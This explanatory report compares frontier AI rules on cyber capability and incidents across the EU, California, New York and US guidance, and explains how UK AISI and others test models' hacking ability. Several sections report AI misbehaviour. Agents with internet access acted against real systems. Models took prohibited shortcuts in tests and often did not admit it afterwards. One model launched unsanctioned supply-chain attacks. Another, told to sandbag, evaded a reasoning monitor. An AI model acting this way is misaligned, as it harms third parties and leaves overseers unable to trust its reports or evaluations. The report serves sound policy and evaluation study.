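# Frontier AI standards for cyber capabilities and serious incidents: international convergence and disputed legal meaning

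## What frontier AI standards are and how they relate to law

Frontier AI standards are stated practices for building, testing and running the most capable AI models. Developers write some of them, government agencies and industry bodies write others, and since 2024 legislators have put a number of them into law. Many address models that can break into computer systems, or events in which a model causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. Much the same practices now appear in the European Union, California, New York and US federal guidance, sometimes in nearly the same words, but their legal weight differs much more than their content. A developer that skips a given step may face a fine in one jurisdiction and only criticism in another.

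### Which models count

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can handle many unrelated tasks, such as translating a contract and debugging a program. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) similarly defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. A relative definition stays current as the technology improves, but a developer cannot be sure whether a new model will qualify, because that depends on what rivals have built. Legislators have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance.

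The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties in this field for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these are the most advanced models at a given moment, plus any with an equivalent impact. Under the legal test in the Commission's consolidated *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. The EU's supervisor can grant a waiver for models above it, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

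California's computing threshold is ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions annually and recommend changes, but the statute doesn't let any official apply the law to an individual model below the threshold.

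Two hypothetical companies show how these numerical thresholds affect a developer's duties. The first trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumption covers that model, but California does not class it as a frontier model. The second company has revenue of $100 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. California requires it to report what the state calls critical safety incidents, but not to publish a safety framework, the document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, its danger thresholds and its safeguards. The statute's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, so the second company cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to report.

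### Standards, commitments and duties

An operational standard is a stated practice for running, testing or monitoring a model, whether or not it is legally binding. A recent example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defence). It offers ten voluntary practices to organisations that train or test AI agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to take actions by themselves. The practices range from preparing technical controls to notifying the government. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include a strict list of permitted network connections, decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary, and a check that containment works before anyone restarts the agent.

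("Super intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term, and for now it carries the same legal definition as the old one, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported.)

A voluntary commitment adds a promise from a named party. President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, commission independent outside assessments and set up board committees to receive the results. The accord names cyber security as an area that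 needs safeguards. It is "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue to enforce it, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

A binding duty is a rule that an authority can enforce against a developer who never agreed to it. SB 53 contains several, including the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

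A practice can move from one of these categories to another without any change in its wording, as safety frameworks did. The California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already made such documents an industry practice voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently enough. SB 53 then required every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The company still chooses the text, but California's Attorney General can now sue it for departing from that text. SB 53 also lets state officials designate a federal guidance document as equivalent to California's own incident reporting rules, and a developer that opts to follow the federal document then breaks state law if it falls short of it. Courts can also give a practice legal force, but more slowly. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the October practices to become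 a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, but they cite no ruling for this, and the agencies expressly disclaimed giving legal guidance.

Officials also sometimes blur these categories. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group with 120 days to recommend federal policy, described incident reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Anadolu Agency's account of an Axios story, adds that the report specified no way to monitor compliance and no penalty. The statement looks more like a demand than a binding duty, though this evidence is third-hand.

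### The bodies involved

Several organisations recur in this field. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models and receives their reports of serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, receives and reviews reports of critical safety incidents, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models, largely by agreement with their developers, and has no regulatory powers.

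Its American counterpart is the AI industry's main point of contact with the US government for testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

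Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, exchange information about safety. The slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. A developer that warns other Forum members about an attack has shared information, but it must still file a report if a statute requires one.

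### From Bletchley to enforcement

Governments' part in this history began in late October 2023. Days before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published nine groups of safety practices that companies were already following or researchers had proposed. These included setting risk thresholds in advance (such as an unacceptable increase in the risk of cyberattacks), committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, telling the government when a model reached one, and sharing information about safety incidents. The government stressed that it was not making any of these practices mandatory. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to part of the list by agreeing to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks.

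California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after objections from industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, without the most contested parts of the earlier bill. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* lists the dropped requirements as mandatory outside audits, testing and certification before launch, and the ability to shut down deployed models. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, in effect from January 2026.

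Europe had moved a little earlier, in July 2025, when the European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that sets out one way to meet the AI Act's binding duties. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), but no regulator could fine providers of general-purpose models for a breach until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

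Most of these texts treated cyber capability as one danger among several, alongside biological weapons and loss of control, but in 2026 it became more prominent. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They reasoned that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and shortens the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it, which leaves defenders less time to repair it. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of restricted models to become broadly available within the year, but noted that they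 cited no specific secret or classified sources. Outsiders therefore have to take the forecast largely on the agencies' authority. The statement advised company boards to patch faster, disconnect systems that need not be online and rehearse for a breach, and it placed no duty on model developers. But governments were already acting on the same worry. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* noted that the warning followed a US decision to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. AI companies also disclosed that year that their own models had taken part in cyberattacks. Until then, the concern had mostly been what criminals might do with a model's hacking ability. It now included what an agent might do unprompted, so a worrying result on a hacking test and a reportable incident could have the same cause.

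### Three levels of convergence

Jurisdictions converge when they come to expect the same things of developers, whether in wording, procedures, or the trigger and consequence of a duty. Wording converges when laws and guidance use matching terms. Procedures converge when developers end up taking the same steps, such as running a hacking test before release or reporting to an authority by a deadline. The trigger is the set of conditions that makes a duty apply, and the consequence is what an authority can do to a developer that fails to meet the duty. When the trigger and consequence both match, the same event has the same legal result in both jurisdictions.

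Shared terms can make standards look more alike than they are. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 both deal with cyber risk, but Kodama and Chen's comparison lists cyber offence in general under the Code and only autonomous cyberattacks, which a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, under SB 53. If a model helps a criminal write an intrusion tool and the criminal directs every step, the risk falls within the Code's category but outside SB 53's. A developer might still use one set of tests and one framework to satisfy both, so the procedures could be identical even where the legal scope differs.

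To compare the triggers and consequences of different laws, it helps to apply them to the same event. Suppose two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, each require a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Northland's law defines an incident as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Southland's law covers any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone is injured. On 3 March a developer discovers that an agent has left its test environment, entered the network of a hospital supplier and copied some files. Nobody is known to be hurt. The developer must report this in Southland by 18 March, but does not have to report it in Northland. If the developer finds out on 20 March that the intrusion delayed a shipment and that a patient was injured as a result, Northland's 15 days start then, and the report is due there by 4 April.

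A table of reporting deadlines would not show how the two countries' rules differ, because the deadlines are the same. If Northland removed its injury requirement, both reports would be due on 18 March, but a difference could remain. If only Southland can fine a developer for not reporting, a developer worried about embarrassment has less reason to report in Northland.

California's legislators made this choice with SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm.

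## How the cyber capability of a model is tested

A law that counts only actual harm applies only after the harm has occurred. To find out beforehand what a model could do, developers and governments run cyber capability evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run them since 2023 and publishes many of its results together with the test designs.

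### Choosing the tasks

The simplest tasks each test a single skill. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data (the flag) in a vulnerable system and the model must break in and retrieve it. By spring 2026 AISI had 95 single-skill tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert might need about 12 hours, Digital Today reported. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

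A real attack combines dozens of such steps over hours, days or weeks. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model can attack safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from outside. The designers also planted a route for it to find, there are no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded from the first success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

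Failures on a range also need interpretation. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT that comes before the industrial equipment, so the failure gave little information about its ability to attack that equipment.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far a model gets from triggering the flaw towards running code of its choice. The private testing company Irregular tests models on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported success rates of 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy challenges in that suite, and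 30% and 15% on the medium ones. Because the two suites measure different abilities, a reader cannot rank two models by comparing a percentage from one suite with a percentage from the other.

### Tools, budgets and safeguards

A language model only produces text, so the tester connects it to a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The tester also limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model can read and write. AISI allows 100 million tokens for an attempt at a cyber range and up to 50 million for its harder single-skill tasks, but only 2.5 million when it compares models over several years.

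The token budget can decide whether a model passes. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest single-skill tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, models were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would do better with more. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly if a real attacker could use more tokens than the tester did.

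Public versions of many frontier models refuse dangerous hacking requests, and developers also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Testers usually switch these safeguards off when they want to measure underlying ability, as the British and American institutes did in July 2026 for the closed US models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The result estimates what a model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody got around them. A separate test is needed to measure how well the safeguards hold. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, kept its own safeguards during the evaluation, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision.

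Internet access makes a test more realistic and more dangerous. Human attackers download tools, so AISI gave its agents a live connection in some tests. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what the agents could do with the connection. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real systems. AISI described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

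### Repeated runs and chance

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each test. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, though AISI's first report on that model gave 2 of 10.

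Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, so a rise from three successes to six may not reflect a real improvement. For three successes in ten, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower limit would succeed three or more times only about 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes, the interval is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the first.

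Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is better. A more direct method is to assume that both checkpoints had the same success rate and calculate how often nine successes in twenty runs would split between them at least as unevenly as three and six. Fisher's exact test, the standard calculation for this, gives about 37%, so the counts on this range are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence.

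| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
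| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Counting only complete successes also discards information, because a run that fails at step 31 counts the same as one that fails at step 2. Evaluators therefore also report the average number of steps reached. Kimi K3's single success is statistically compatible with a success rate as high as GPT-5.5's. But it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5, and UK AISI and CAISI judged it significantly weaker.

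### Comparing models with human experts

Evaluators can compare very different kinds of tasks by how long each takes a human. AISI timed experts on over a third of its single-skill tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then uses a model's success rate across all the tasks to calculate a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may be much faster or slower.

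In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8 times a year at the earlier rate and almost six times at the newer one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

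The method is weakest for the most capable models. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, few experts have been timed on them, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Without the 2.5 million token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

In independent estimates, the horizon also doubles in months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus reported a horizon of about three hours for the best models, compared with 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, but the models are different and Lyptus used a success rate of 50%. A lower required success rate gives the same model a longer horizon. For software engineering in general, AISI calculated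 a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The choice of tasks, models and success rate could easily account for the differences between these estimates.

### A harder range

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network keeps office, management and research systems apart, protects its internal traffic and runs automated security software on its machines. Nobody deliberately built an attack route into it. The model starts with a connection but no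 login details, and it has to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that one GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

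But a mistake in the network's configuration made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. It plans to test the outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and no security team was watching the network. So the result is good evidence that these models can find their own route through a hardened network once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can get the foothold or evade an alert defender. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any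 hardened organisation, but he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

### What a model does unasked

All of these tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. Its tendency to take harmful actions that nobody requested is a separate property, which researchers call propensity. A model can be very capable and still keep strictly to its task, or overstep its task constantly but be too weak to do much damage.

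AISI looked for such behaviour in its own cyber tests by counting how often models cheated, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. All five models it examined cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often failed to admit it when testers questioned them afterwards. In September AISI added a simulation to test whether models attack unprompted. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or services that the real target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

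Cheating also distorts capability scores. A model that retrieves a flag through a forbidden shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but an automatic scorer may still record a success. Evaluators therefore have to read what the agent did as well as check whether it found the flag. Runs can last 15 hours and fill tens of millions of tokens, and AISI has released software to help evaluators read them.

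### Who tests, and on what authority

AISI relies on developers' consent to test closed models before release, and works this way with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before the launch. Governments do not need this consent to test a model that is already public. The US institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and found it only modestly better at cyber tasks than an earlier Chinese model.

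In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 made pre-release testing more formal. It provides for the government to have access to a new model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, and for classified benchmarking of the model's abilities. The order expressly creates no permit requirement, so a developer can release a model without the government's approval even if the tests reveal alarming abilities. Classification keeps test tasks from leaking into a model's training data and lets officials test against methods they would not want to publish. However, foreign regulators and outside researchers may be unable to check the results or repeat the test.

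The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Code of Practice explains the method in more detail for companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter says that testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, which in practice rules out a token budget far below what a criminal group could afford. Signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint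 one.

The second exception may prove important, because few organisations can build a range like Zero Energy. California's SB 53 avoids this difficulty because it only requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

### Joint tests and the missing pass mark

Governments have tried to find out whether their AI institutes get the same results when they test the same model. The international network of AI institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and made-up answers. They found that seemingly small differences in method, and in how each institute hosted the model, could change the results. A further exercise in July 2025 aimed to improve methods for testing agents on risks including cyber security threats,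 fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The network was still discussing best practice and open questions when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing resources available to an agent could shift its coding benchmark scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. The same could happen in cyber tests, which also run agents on machines that may not have enough memory or time. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. A gap that small would be weak evidence of a difference in capability if different institutes had tested the two models.

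The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much two governments can standardise when they work together. Both institutes endorsed one set of results from tests that used a cyber range with a known design, a fixed limit of 100 million tokens and ten attempts. But because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

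Evaluators in several countries now agree on much of the procedure. They give the model tools and a generous budget, remove its safeguards when they want to measure ability, repeat the runs, and use cyber ranges as well as single-skill tasks. A regulator could write that procedure into a rule, but setting a passing score would be much harder, partly because scores lose their meaning so quickly. In early April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones. By the time the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, four publicly released closed models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, although AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected that range to remain unbeaten for "a lot longer".

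Setting a pass mark would also require a decision about how much risk to accept, which a test cannot determine. The same score is less worrying in a model that only a few vetted companies can use than in one that anybody can download. The risk also depends on how well potential victims defend themselves, which varies between countries and over time. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a level that OpenAI itself had defined.

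## What a dangerous test result obliges a developer to do

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, calls for further safeguards. A test score does not automatically put a model over this threshold. Someone at the company has to judge whether the evidence shows that ability, and then which safeguards would be enough. European and Californian law constrain both judgements but leave the company much discretion, while British law leaves both entirely to the company.

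### From a score to a decision

Most developers decide when a model needs extra safeguards against cyber risk by looking at its capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). They could instead use its training compute, an estimate of the harm it may cause, or a particular disaster it might make possible. Capabilities are a compromise, because compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and harm is hard to estimate reliably. The Forum advises its member companies to combine several tests with other evidence because a single result is rarely conclusive, though it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would be.

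OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicative scores chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so experts also probe the model by hand and outside firms may test it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the evidence on the model's abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether to release it, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a holistic judgement, and says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

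All of this assumes that the model does its best in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which the company told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately poor answers, but nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The trial doesn't show that Astra ever underperformed without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that did, which weakens any decision that a model is below a threshold.

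### Four companies' thresholds

The Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't patched. The companies' wording in January 2026 was roughly as follows.

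| Company and level | Ability that counts | What the company still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | How hardened is "reasonably" hardened |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | How many systems, and how well protected |
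| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | What is "significant" |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | How much harm to expect |
| Meta | Compromises a fully patched corporate network automatically, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or causes widespread economic damage through scaled fraud | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the outcome |

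OpenAI was still using its wording for Critical in September. Anthropic replaced its policy in February, so its row describes the earlier policy.

The differences matter more when all four are applied to one result. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The attack first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model ideas.

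Anthropic's wording includes chains of zero-day exploits, so this result would count if the company judged the effect significant. The result also comes close to Meta's zero-day outcome. However, Meta's policy, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), depends on how far a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, which could change once a rival releases a similar model. Google DeepMind would need to estimate who would use the ability and how much damage they would do, which no laboratory test measures.

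OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to be able to attack "many" hardened systems, and the evidence that Astra met it was mixed. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI made the cautious choice and decided that Astra met the threshold. A less cautious company could have concluded from the same wording and results that it did not.

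The Forum acknowledges that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" help and little consensus on what counts as best-practice security. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise calls OpenAI's High threshold vague and points out that AI might massively help human attackers before it automates anything.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at Critical it requires such safeguards during development too. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in January, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but did not tie it to a fixed set of safeguards.

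### Risk tiers in the EU, catastrophic risk in California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this, in which a company that signs the Code defines tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and they may also cover its propensities. The company explains in advance how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

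The Code, as quoted by METR, also requires the tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has three cyber tiers, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. If Astra is at Critical, it is also at Tier 3, the highest tier, so on a literal reading of the Code OpenAI needs a fourth.

A fourth tier would also be useful in practice. In November OpenAI gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding weaknesses in software and writing attacks that use them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI rated it Critical, the same as Astra. Without a higher level, a much more capable successor would get the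 same rating, and the scale would give the company no new reason to stop and reconsider.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

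- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

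The legislature covered models that help a human with weapons of mass destruction, but it covered cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. The Code has no such condition. Its category of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people and increasing the damage they can do.

If a criminal gang attacks an electricity company with malicious code written by a model, approves every step itself and causes $2 billion of damage, only the Code covers the risk.

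If the gang gives an agent a single instruction, to shut the company down, and leaves it alone for three days, both texts cover the case. The case is harder if a gang member checks the agent's progress every morning and tells it to carry on. SB 53 does not define "meaningful" oversight, so a court might have to decide whether a daily check is enough.

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns attacks by a model acting without human intervention or given only a high-level goal, which is close to the risk covered by California's SB 53. A model could reach the High threshold by automating the search for flaws while people run the attacks. That risk matters under the Code but may fall outside SB 53's definition.

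OpenAI nevertheless uses one document for both jurisdictions. The document's description of cyber offence follows the Code, and its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's SB 53. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, California's Attorney General might try to enforce even cyber promises that go beyond the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It is unclear from the statute whether such an attempt would succeed.

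### Astra from August to September 2026

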